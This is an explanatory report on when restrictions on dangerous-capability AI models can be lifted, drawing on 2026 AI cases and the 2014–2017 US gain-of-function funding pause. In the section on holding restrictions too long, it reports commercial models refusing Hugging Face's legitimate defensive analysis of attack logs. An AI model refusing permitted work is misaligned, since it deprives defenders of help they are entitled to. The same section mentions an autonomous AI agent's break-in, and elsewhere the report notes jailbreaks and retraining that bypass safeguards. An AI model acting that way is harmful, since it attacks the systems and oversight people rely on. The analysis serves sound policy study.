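# Criteria and evidence for lifting restrictions on dangerous-capability AI models

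## What lifting a restriction means and what counts as evidence

Governments and AI companies sometimes restrict who may use an AI model, or for what, because it could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They usually expect to relax these restrictions later, and then have to say what would justify doing so. There is no agreed standard for when a restriction should be relaxed.

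In April 2026, the US AI company Anthropic gave access to its model Claude Mythos Preview only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company said it wanted everyone to have models of this class eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, so someone would have to decide when those safeguards were good enough.

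Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated June 2, stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built those safeguards. One week later, the company released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The April and June 2 announcements describe the required safeguards in words ("strong and precise enough") but give no test result that would be sufficient for public release.

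The question now concerns stronger models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a fair warning against treating non-release as risk-free.

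### Forms of restriction, and ways of easing one

The strictest restriction on a finished model is not to release it. A developer can also give it only to selected partners, as Anthropic did in April, or release it to everyone but block certain topics with a safety classifier. This is a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Governments can require an export licence before a company provides a model to foreigners. In June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all access to two Anthropic models. Governments can also pause research, usually by withholding funding.

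Developers have more options for models that run on their own servers. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists limits that a company can impose after release: banning particular users or admitting only listed ones, capping the number of prompts, removing features, forbidding high-stakes uses, and shutting the model down. Its shutdown category includes a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it. A company can combine these limits, for instance by keeping a model's full abilities available to outside auditors while giving everyone else a narrower version.

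Easing can be just as fine-grained. Full lifting, where anyone may use the model for anything lawful, is rare among the cases from 2026. On June 9, Anthropic eased its restrictions only partly. The public got Fable 5 with its blocks on hacking and sensitive biology still in place, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5 with some safeguards removed. Giving vetted users what remains blocked for others is called trusted access, and in October 2026 Anthropic extended it to security professionals in three tiers. A developer can also widen access for a trial period, after which the old limit returns unless someone decides otherwise.

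These options call for different evidence. To admit a bank's security team, a developer mostly needs to know who they are and whether they can keep the model from leaking. Public access requires evidence of how well the classifier resists attempts to defeat it. No one can answer whether a restriction "can be lifted" without specifying who would get access and which blocks would stay in place.

### Exit conditions and the burden of proof

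An exit condition is what must be true or done before a restriction ends. Procedural conditions require completing a step, such as setting up a review body. Evidential conditions require evidence that the risk is low enough.

A US order of May 2025 set a procedural condition. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), it told federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties, here ones that could make a pathogen more dangerous) until the government had revised its oversight framework. Anyone can check whether the revision is finished, but it can be finished without making the experiments any less risky. Anthropic's wish for adequate safeguards is closer to an evidential condition, and its weakness is that people can disagree indefinitely about whether it has been met. The moratorium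 that O'Brien and colleagues list falls between the two. It ends when reviewers approve, which is a procedural event, but how much evidence supports that approval depends on whether the reviewers have grounds on which they could refuse.

Older industries often use a number as the evidential condition, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Under US aviation rules, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues would like AI decisions to rest on similar limits, but they judge present estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide a release on their own, and they note that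 a hard numerical limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They advise choosing a tolerable level of risk, working out which capabilities would exceed it, and testing for those capabilities. They also argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to choose the level. In practice, an evidential condition for an AI model is usually a claim about what the model can do or what its safeguards stop, and estimating the probability of harm from that claim requires judgment.

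Because the evidence is so often inconclusive, the default matters a great deal. If release is the default, those who want a restriction must show that the model is dangerous, and a model nobody is sure about is released. The same model stays restricted if restriction is the default, because the developer must then show that it is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes cases from 2025 in which developers accepted the burden of proof themselves. Testing had found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had the dangerous capability, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would find some, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent. In these cases, though, the companies still released the models, and adding safeguards is a much smaller concession than withholding a model.

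*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal case for requiring developers to prove that their models are safe. It draws on a dissenting opinion by Judge Weeramantry in the *Nuclear Tests* litigation, which put the burden of proof on the party threatening the damage when that damage may be irreversible and that party holds most of the information. The argument about information seems right for AI, since a developer knows its own model far better than any outsider does. But the paper would keep products off the market until their potential adverse effects "are fully understood", and it is hard to see how any general-purpose model could meet that standard.

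A gentler version appears in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes that a system not yet shown to be safe should get the narrowest access its tier allows, or a provisional place in the next tier up, until the developer supplies the evidence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) is somewhat more wary of restrictions. It accepts vetting and testing but warns that broadly suppressing dual-use capabilities could impede medicine, public health and defensive research, and it recommends controls on dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than on whole fields of science. One could reconcile the two by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to close a whole field or open a specific dangerous capability.

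Someone must also judge whether the burden of proof has been met. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for developers to present a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, and says states must build the capacity to check it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that under existing company frameworks, the developer selects the risk categories, sets the thresholds and then judges its own mitigations sufficient. If so, a developer that formally bears the burden of proof also decides whether it has met it.

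### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence come up repeatedly in decisions to ease a restriction.

- Capability tests measure what the model can do in a dangerous field, and ideally its uplift, meaning how much it adds to what a person could do with other available tools. A low score reassures only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. For that reason the US company Thinking Machines Lab, as it explains in Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), fine-tuned its own Inkling models to elicit their worst-case behaviour before publishing them.
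- Safeguard tests measure what gets past the blocks. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to defeat the safeguards, often by looking for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around them. Testers have to count false negatives (harmful requests that get through) and false positives (harmless ones that the system blocks), because a classifier that refuses everything would score perfectly on the former.
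- Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling's weights largely on this ground, while calling such a finding important but not sufficient, since a model of ordinary ability can still make harmful capability easier to use. There is a further catch: every release raises the baseline against which people will judge the next one.
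- Independent review means that someone other than the developer does the testing or examines the results. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. How much weight a review deserves depends on who chose the reviewers, what access they had, and whether a bad result could have stopped anything.
- Experience from limited use comes from the people who already have access. By June 2026 the initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws with Mythos Preview, and in a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects Anthropic reported 6,202 more by the model's own estimate. These figures are strong evidence of what the model can do. They are weak evidence about what the public would do with it, because vetted partners have little reason to attack the safeguards.
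- Readiness of defenders is the state of the world into which the model goes. For software it means patches that organisations have installed. Anthropic itself said in June that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, so a growing count of discovered flaws could even mean that defenders were falling behind.

The last of these is evidence about the model's surroundings, so a restriction can become unnecessary or urgent while the model stays the same. Thinking Machines Lab makes the point that models a company holds back can become less risky as defences improve. They also become less distinctive as other models catch up. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight systems performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Commey (2026), in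 *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, cites this finding and warns that equal test performance is only one input, since attackers may take longer than the gap suggests to put a substitute to use.

### Lifting too early and holding too long

If a restriction ends too early, attackers get a capability before anyone is ready for it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that developers, in their own reports, and government AI institutes now consider a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror event credible.

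Keeping a restriction too long also does harm, though this is easier to overlook. Defenders and medical researchers go without the model. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent and needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. Commey recounts that commercial models refused the material because it contained real attack commands, and that the team finished the job with GLM 5.2, a model it ran on its own machines. This is one incident, and nobody has measured how common such refusals are, but it is a clear case of a false positive hindering legitimate defensive work. Withholding a model also concentrates power. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out in April 2026 that a single private company could now break into a great deal of software, and that the incentive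 to steal its model had risen accordingly. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes independently about AI, thought the delay was worthwhile and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

Whether withholding a model is reasonable depends on whom it delays. In Commey's model, a group without access finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year, so the probability that it still has none after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the capability is worth $q$ to the group, releasing the AI model today adds $q e^{-\lambda t}$ to the value the group can expect to have at time $t$. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who can steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At the one-year mark, release would add about 39% of the capability's value for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders,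 so withholding it deprives the defenders of a larger share.

That seems to favour release when opportunistic attackers are left out. These attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so they gain nearly all of $q$. Once they are included, the ranking depends on how many there are and how much damage each could do. Commey chose the rates to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data, and the quantities that would settle a real case remain unmeasured. In the same model, early access gives defenders a head start only if they deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. To apply this test, a reviewer needs records of when defenders installed patches.

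Whoever decides when to lift a restriction does not bear the full harm of either misuse or unnecessary delay. Commey notes that a company selling controlled access keeps earning from it whether or not the delay protects anyone. A company that gains customers through open release may leave third parties to suffer the harm from misuse. Employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

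### What a developer can take back

Releasing a model too early is a less serious mistake if someone can undo it. If the model is hosted, meaning that users reach it over the internet while it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can close accounts, tighten the classifier or withdraw the model, but cannot take back answers the model has already given. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a pathogen design that a user has already circulated, where further limits may prevent a repeat but cannot contain the original incident.

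Published weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, are different because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer's knowledge. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) states that such models cannot be contained after release and that others can retrain them to bypass their built-in safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* adds that people modify and re-upload the copies, that the copies send no information back to the developer, and that a safety evaluation of the original does not carry over to the modified versions.

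A developer can therefore treat hosted release partly as an experiment, but evidence for publishing weights has to be good enough in advance. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which remains committed to open weights, adopted a policy in December 2026 under which it assesses hosted service and weight release separately. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that whenever the company plans to publish a model's weights, it tests that model without the guardrails that protect the hosted version.

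Hosted models are harder to withdraw in practice than in principle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on them. Once hospitals or banks rely on a model, shutting it down can do harm, and customers will press for its return. The researchers recommend "an extremely high bar" for re-deploying a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, and advise developers to write exceptions into service contracts so that uptime promises do not oblige them to restore a dangerous model.

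### The comparison with biology

People have long looked to biology for precedents. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) discussed the Asilomar conference, where scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on certain genetic-engineering experiments and offered safety guidelines for continuing research. Gain-of-function research is now the usual comparison, and a good one, because the work can help develop vaccines or cause harm, experts disagree about the size of the risk, and the US government publicly paused funding for some of it in 2014, reviewed it, and ended the pause. Few other restrictions on dangerous knowledge have left such a full record of how officials decided to lift them.

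The fit is poor in one important respect, because a grant pause stops money for experiments that have not happened yet, while a model restriction limits the use of something that already exists. A thief can copy the model, and a competitor may match it within months. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Officials can take years to review a grant pause, but if a company takes that long to review a model restriction, the same capabilities may already be available elsewhere.

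Evidence is easier to get for an AI model than for an experiment that has not been funded. Reviewers can only reason about what the experiment might produce, but they can test a finished model before anyone decides.

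## The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research and its review

The dispute that led to the pause began in late 2011, when two laboratories reported H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets through the air. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one group, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other. Ferrets are the usual stand-in for humans in flu research, so the results suggested that the virus might be able to cause a human pandemic. H5N1 seldom infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

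The first argument was about publishing the papers. The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), its advisory panel on research that could be misused. According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), the board found legal and logistical barriers to publishing the papers with details removed, and eventually recommended publishing revised versions in full. Both papers appeared in June 2012.

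In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu scientists announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments of this kind, to give governments and scientific organisations time to discuss the risks and benefits. They did not specify what result the discussion had to produce. The moratorium lasted about a year, and the scientists declared it over in January 2013. They said it had served its purpose in some countries, because they had explained the work and their precautions and governments had had time to review their rules. They asked colleagues in countries that had not yet decided on conditions for the research, including the United States, to keep waiting. In February 2013, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a framework for funding such studies.

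The scientists therefore applied a procedural condition and judged for themselves whether they had met it. Better rules may well have made the work safer, but no one had estimated by how much.

### The funding pause of October 2014

In the summer of 2014, a series of accidents at US federal laboratories became public. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, a CDC laboratory had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. None of the accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made it harder to argue that good laboratories could be trusted with more dangerous viruses, and on October 17 the government paused funding for gain-of-function research.

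HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) sets out the terms of the pause. The government would release no new money for projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. Researchers could still test natural strains unless they expected the tests to make a virus more harmful or transmissible. The pause did not cover computer modelling or work that produced no infectious virus.

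HHS explained in November that the government had stopped affected work done under contract but had only asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) added that the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of this research, would give affected projects no continuation money. The agency would still accept new applications, score them as usual, and might steer applicants towards experiments that the pause did not cover.

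The exit condition was again procedural. The pause would last "until a robust and broad deliberative process is completed" and the government had adopted a new policy based on it. The announcement set no maximum level of risk for the research, but it did set a timetable of six months for the advisory stage and three for writing the policy. An open-ended pause with a target date is reasonable if the reviewers mostly need time, but less suitable if they need data that nobody has collected, and missing data turned out to be much of the problem.

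The head of a funding agency could exempt a project from the pause only by determining in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Scientists applied through the agency's programme staff, who passed a request to the head if they thought it might qualify. Exemptions depended on the need for the work, and the announcement did not require evidence that an exempted project was less risky than the others.

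Published counts of the affected projects differ. NIH first identified 18 that the pause might cover, and HHS warned that this number could change as NIH reviewed the details with investigators. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025) also gives 18 projects and contracts, of which 7 later received exemptions. But when the pause ended, NIH's director, Francis Collins, said that 21 projects had been stopped and 10 had received exceptions. Most likely, 18 and 7 are early figures, and 21 and 10 are running totals for the whole period. *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, CIDRAP, fits this reading because it dates the first loosening to about two months after the pause began. On either count, about 40 to 50% of the projects went ahead before the review had produced a policy.

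The pause also stopped some work that it may not have covered. Ryan Ritterson, who worked on the government's risk assessment, told NSABB in 2016 that many researchers had stopped because they feared the moratorium might cover their projects. Ritterson asked for named officials who could tell scientists when it did not cover their work. Nobody seems to have counted these cases, so the official figures probably understate how much work the pause stopped.

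### The steps of the review

On October 22, 2014, five days after the announcement, the government asked NSABB to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research and to recommend how officials should evaluate proposals for it. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, were to hold public meetings in parallel. At the first meeting, in December 2014, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman set out considerations for the coming risk assessment, according to the National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015).

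In March 2015, NIH awarded a $1.1 million contract for the assessment to Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland. In May, NSABB unanimously approved its *Framework for Guiding the Conduct of Risk and Benefit Assessments* (2015), which set out what the consultants should cover. Gryphon had eight months for the study, and its draft report, dated December 8, ran to 1,001 pages. NIH also commissioned an ethics paper from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia.

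NSABB's working group finished a first draft of its own conclusions on December 23, about two weeks after the date on Gryphon's report. Outsiders had until the end of the month to comment in time for the January meeting. Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation commented on only one chapter because he thought it nearly impossible to follow the whole analysis in less than a month.

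The board discussed both documents in January 2016. In March the National Academies held their second symposium, which Millett, Husbands and colleagues summarised in *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016). By May the working group had extensively revised its December draft, NSABB's *Working Paper on Gain of Function Studies* (2015), which had presented its findings as preliminary. The significant changes were to the findings and recommendations. After the symposium, for example, the group added a call for an outside advisory body. The board unanimously adopted the revised draft on May 24 with a few minor edits (CIDRAP, *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*). The advisory stage had taken 19 months instead of six.

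### How Gryphon estimated risk

Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented the results to NSABB as the study's principal investigator. For accidents, Gryphon treated risk as a product of three quantities,

$$R = p \times e \times c,$$

where $p$ is the probability that a laboratory accident infects someone outside containment, $e$ the probability that the infection grows into an outbreak that escapes local control, and $c$ the harm done by the pandemic that follows. For $p$, the analysts used fault trees, diagrams that trace which combinations of equipment failure and human error would let a virus out. Standard epidemic models supplied $e$ and $c$. Where the scientific literature had gaps, the team interviewed laboratory workers, safety staff and public health officials.

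The team had good models for the spread of a disease but very little data on $p$. Most dangerous laboratory accidents begin with a human mistake, and Casagrande told a National Academies meeting in February 2016 that almost no one had measured how often people in biology laboratories make them. Gryphon borrowed error rates from other industries. It then avoided most of the difficulty by reporting a comparison, in which the risk of working with a modified virus is divided by the risk of the same work with the natural one:

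$$\frac{R_{\text{modified}}}{R_{\text{natural}}} = \frac{e_{\text{modified}}}{e_{\text{natural}}} \times \frac{c_{\text{modified}}}{c_{\text{natural}}}$$

The unknown $p$ cancels if people spill or mishandle a modified virus as often as a natural one, which Gryphon thought was usually the case. In one of Casagrande's worked examples, a modified seasonal flu strain was two to three times as likely to escape local control and could cause ten times as many deaths, so the risk was roughly 20 to 30 times as high.

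The method can rank experiments even when nobody knows how dangerous any of them is. A reviewer could use it to decide which projects need stricter containment. But the reviewer could not decide whether to fund the work from a factor of 20 alone, because that decision depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

### What the assessment found

Most laboratory accidents do not cause outbreaks. For seasonal flu, Gryphon estimated that about 2% of laboratory-acquired infections would start a local outbreak and that about 20% of those outbreaks would lead to a pandemic, so about 0.4% of infections would lead to one.

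Stricter containment greatly reduced the estimated chance of a laboratory infection. On a scale where the chance for seasonal flu at the ordinary containment level is 1, Gryphon estimated 0.10 for pandemic flu strains, 0.03 for the SARS virus and 0.01 for the MERS virus, all of which scientists handle in stricter laboratories. Moving modified seasonal strains into such laboratories might cancel out the extra risk from the modification. If so, a funder could allow some experiments on condition of better containment, without first determining their absolute risk.

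Only some kinds of gain-of-function work raised the risk substantially, most often those that increased transmissibility. In the January results, a flu virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected posed more risk than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits posed less total risk than the natural 1918 flu virus, which scientists were already allowed to study. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) treated increases of five- to tenfold or more in these results as substantial and warned that a twofold difference probably fell within the uncertainty of the data.

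Gryphon treated deliberate misuse separately. Nobody could estimate how often someone would steal a virus from a laboratory, so the analysts calculated how often it would have to happen to matter as much as accidents. For an act that secretly infected a member of the public, this break-even rate was once every 50 to 200 years. Given how often comparable thefts had happened in the past, Casagrande concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety. This method is useful when a threat's frequency is unknown, because a reviewer only has to judge whether the true rate is above or below the break-even rate.

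The analysts also asked whether published results could help someone cause harm. For influenza, they found little additional risk because the relevant information was already public. This is a marginal-risk argument in which earlier publications set the baseline. For coronaviruses, Casagrande's January slides described a significant remaining risk, limited by practical obstacles to the research, but NSABB's summary called the information risk small for influenza, SARS and MERS.

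To assess benefits, Gryphon collected arguments for and against the research from the literature, contacted the people who had made them, and asked whether a safer method could deliver each result. For some benefits, there was no substitute. Flu vaccine makers depend on virus strains that grow well in production, and developing these strains counts as gain-of-function research. To test drugs and vaccines against coronaviruses, scientists needed animals that become ill the way people do. The research's value for monitoring bird flu in nature was more doubtful. Gryphon judged that such studies could inform decisions about which vaccines to prepare but that other data contributed more, and NSABB noted that the claimed benefit had strong proponents and critics.

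### Criticism of the evidence, and the replies

Gryphon's one attempt to estimate absolute risk attracted the sharpest criticism. Its analysts knew of no laboratory-acquired infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years. They assumed that three might have gone unnoticed, and calculated from this that accidents across all these laboratories could trigger a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

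Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, found the absence of any infections hard to believe, because a flu researcher who catches seasonal flu will probably assume it came from outside the lab, or may have no symptoms. He also complained that Gryphon had ignored accident records from laboratories working with other dangerous pathogens, and that the chapter gave no sources for many of its figures.

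His other objection was to the way Gryphon presented the result. A pandemic every few thousand years sounds remote, so Klotz converted Gryphon's numbers into expected deaths for laboratories working on a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between mammals. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.0015 a year for each laboratory. Multiplying by 0.03 for SARS-level containment, and by the 0.4% chance that an infection leads to a pandemic, gives

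$$0.0015 \times 0.03 \times 0.004 = 1.8 \times 10^{-7}$$

pandemics per laboratory per year. That is one in about 5.6 million years. If the pandemic infected a quarter of the world and killed 5% of those infected, about 90 million people would die, so each laboratory would cause an expected 16.4 deaths a year. Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study with 16 expected deaths among its subjects, and he called for a ban on making and studying such viruses.

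The calculation shows that a tiny probability can still be unacceptable, but it does not establish the figure of 16.4 deaths a year. The estimate is proportional to the fatality rate, and nobody knew how deadly the modified viruses would be in people. At 60%, the World Health Organization's figure for natural H5N1, the estimate is about 197 deaths a year, and at the fraction of 1% that some virologists defended, it is below 3.3. Klotz also suspected that Gryphon's 0.4% was up to 50 times too low, which would raise his estimate to as much as 820. An ethics board would also want to know how many lives the research might save, which neither Klotz nor Gryphon had estimated.

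Gryphon accepted much of the criticism about data. Its report called the historical infection rate a weak basis for an absolute estimate, so its main results were relative. Ritterson and Casagrande later wrote in the journal *mSphere* that the missing data amounted to "large and stunning gaps" in knowledge of laboratory safety, and that researchers could in theory collect the data. In February 2016 Casagrande had called for at least as much investment in studying human error in biology laboratories as in the chemical, nuclear and transport industries, because the worst biological accident could be far more harmful.

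Estimates of relative risk had their own problem, because they depended on the choice of baseline. Gryphon first compared modified pandemic strains with the 1918 virus, reasoning that work with it was permitted and so it could represent the "maximum allowable risk". Hardly any modification looked important next to such a dangerous virus. NSABB pointed out that a high-risk baseline can hide a serious danger and a low-risk one can make a modest danger look alarming. Gryphon's own results showed the effect. In January, increased transmissibility had added little to the risk of pandemic strains. By February, the analysts had taken into account that many people now have some immunity to the 1918 strain, and increased transmissibility now added to the risk.

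Casagrande replied that any comparison strain would be arbitrary until someone decided how much risk was acceptable. He asked whether it made sense to stop funding work on new strains while still funding work on more dangerous natural ones, and suggested that the government set a maximum tolerable risk for each level of containment, regardless of the pathogen. His diagnosis of the dispute seems right to me.

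 Much of the argument that looked like a disagreement about laboratory safety was a disagreement about how much risk to accept.

The benefits were even harder to weigh. NSABB praised the assessment as comprehensive and objective, but noted that Gryphon had not estimated how likely any benefit was or how much good it would do. The report expressed risks as multiples of an unknown baseline and only described the benefits, so the two had no common unit. The board acknowledged that this might be the best anyone could do with the available information.

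### Who did the reviewing

NIH funded most of the research covered by the pause. It also administered NSABB, managed the review and supervised Gryphon and Selgelid. It therefore had an interest in the outcome, even if everyone involved acted in good faith. Gryphon's sources raise a similar concern, because its analysts interviewed only researchers about the details of laboratory practice. Casagrande defended this by saying that nobody else knew those details. That is probably true, but NSABB found that the report did not always document the interviews well enough for readers to judge the reliability of the information.

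Just before the final vote, Lentzos and Evans (2016) warned in *Four steps to rebuild trust in biology* that public trust in biologists was precarious. At the meeting, Tyler John, a member of NIH's bioethics department speaking as a private citizen, suggested that scientists proposing gain-of-function research should have to obtain an independent risk assessment and include its cost in the project.

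The best reply to critics of the review is that it was unusually open. Federal law required NSABB to take public comments, and the board held six public meetings on the subject. Gryphon published its draft, which allowed Klotz to redo the calculation and reach a different conclusion. The working group also changed its findings after hearing criticism. This openness makes errors easier to find, but the heads of the agencies that funded the work still decided on exemptions.

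### What NSABB recommended

Selgelid's ethics paper had placed studies on a spectrum from clearly acceptable to clearly unacceptable, advising against a simple division into permitted and forbidden research. It urged funders to stay as near the acceptable end as they could. NSABB compared several general rules for deciding under uncertainty. A precautionary rule would put the burden of proof on those who wanted to do the research, and a permissive one on those who wanted to stop it. Maximising expected benefit would require probabilities that nobody had. The board drew on several of these approaches and particularly favoured an adaptive one, in which the government sets controls using the best available information, collects data on how they work, and revises them.

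NSABB's central finding was that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. It called this subset "gain-of-function research of concern" and defined it as research expected to produce a pathogen that is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Existing policies did not cover all such research, especially when it was privately funded. The board also found that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits would not justify their risks.

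It declined to list them. The working group argued that reviewers can judge a study only when they know its scientific details, and that risks and benefits change as new diseases and treatments appear. Instead it proposed that a panel drawn from several disciplines review each proposal before funding, and approve it only if it satisfied eight principles:

1. Peer reviewers have found the proposal scientifically worthwhile and likely to have a high impact on its field.
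2. Scientific evidence indicates that the expected pathogen could arise naturally.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible and equally effective method could answer the same question at less risk.
5. The investigator and institution have shown that they can work safely and respond to accidents and security breaches.
6. The researchers expect to share the results broadly, within the law.
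7. The funding arrangement allows for risk management and continuing oversight.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The third principle is an evidential condition that requires a panel to make, for a single proposal, the comparison that Gryphon could not make for the whole field. The panel has some advantages because it knows the virus, the laboratory and the purpose, but it still lacks accident rates and an agreed limit on risk. The fifth principle is easier to apply because an institution can document its safety record, training and emergency plans.

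To help fill in the missing evidence, NSABB also asked the government to consider collecting data on laboratory accidents. At the May meeting it added a similar proposal for the decisions of local review committees, so that institutions would not treat the same experiment differently. Ritterson urged officials to include near misses in the accident data. The board also wanted oversight of privately funded research, stronger laboratory safety in general, talks with other countries, and an outside advisory body to examine how the policy was working. It recommended that the government build the new controls into existing policies where possible.

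Gryphon's staff still saw gaps between their results and the recommendations. Casagrande told the May meeting that the draft did not fit well with the assessment's findings on experiments involving evasion of immunity. Corey Meyer asked the board to consider leaving out studies that would make a laboratory strain no more dangerous than its natural relatives, which was another form of the baseline question.

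NSABB's advice did not bind the government or end the pause. Gerald Epstein of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who was coordinating the next stage, told the board that some recommendations would be easy to turn into policy and others would not. Affected projects without an exemption had to wait until December 2017, when HHS adopted a new framework and NIH lifted the pause, which officials had expected to last less than a year.

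## How the pause ended in 2017 and what followed

The pause ended on December 19, 2017, three years and two months after it began, under terms the White House had set that January. Those terms did not require anyone to find that the research had become safer.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the January document, *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), in the last days of the Obama administration. It described how a federal agency should review projects expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The policy used this term for a pathogen that scientists have made more transmissible or virulent and that meets both parts of NSABB's definition by spreading widely among people and causing serious illness. An agency that adopted such a review process would "have satisfied the requirements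 for lifting that agency's moratorium".

HHS adopted its framework eleven months later, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) gives the framework as the reason. Francis Collins wrote in a statement for NIH (2017) that the agency had acted "in response to today's release" of the framework.

The pause could therefore end once HHS adopted a review process, even if HHS had not yet tried the process on a single project. Neither the guidance nor the notice specifies an accident rate or a level of risk that would have kept the pause in place. That condition was consistent with the 2014 announcement and with NIH's *US Gain of Function Policy Development Process* (2016), official slides that described the pause as "pending adoption of a new policy".

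Under the guidance, OSTP and the agency could remove a pathogen from the new review system if they agreed, after consulting several other departments, that new information about its risks or benefits made the review inappropriate. Removing one pathogen from review therefore required new evidence, whereas ending the pause for the whole field had required only a new procedure.

This arrangement has a reasonable defence. Lifting the pause did not automatically restart the paused projects, because any that fell under the framework had to pass its review first. HHS had replaced a decision about the whole field with decisions about individual proposals, where reviewers would at least know the virus and the laboratory. Whether these reviews adequately replaced the pause depends on what the reviewers asked and which proposals they saw.

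### The eight criteria

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) gave the reviewers eight criteria, in the same order as NSABB's eight principles. Five were essentially unchanged. They required that the benefits justify the risks (third), that no equally effective but safer method exist (fourth), that the investigator and institution be capable (fifth), that the funding allow continuing oversight (seventh) and that the research be ethically justified (eighth).

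The other three differed from NSABB's version. The first criterion required an independent expert review to find the research scientifically sound, but no longer required that the research be likely to have a high impact on its field.

The second criterion required reviewers to judge the pathogen a credible source of a future human pandemic, whereas NSABB had asked for evidence that it could arise naturally. This is presumably because studying a virus that would never arise in nature does little to prepare anyone for a real pandemic.

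The sixth concerned publication. NSABB had expected researchers to share their results broadly, while HHS wanted results "responsibly communicated" but did not define the phrase. Michael Osterholm, a former NSABB member, told CIDRAP he was concerned about the work going ahead before anyone had settled which findings should be public.

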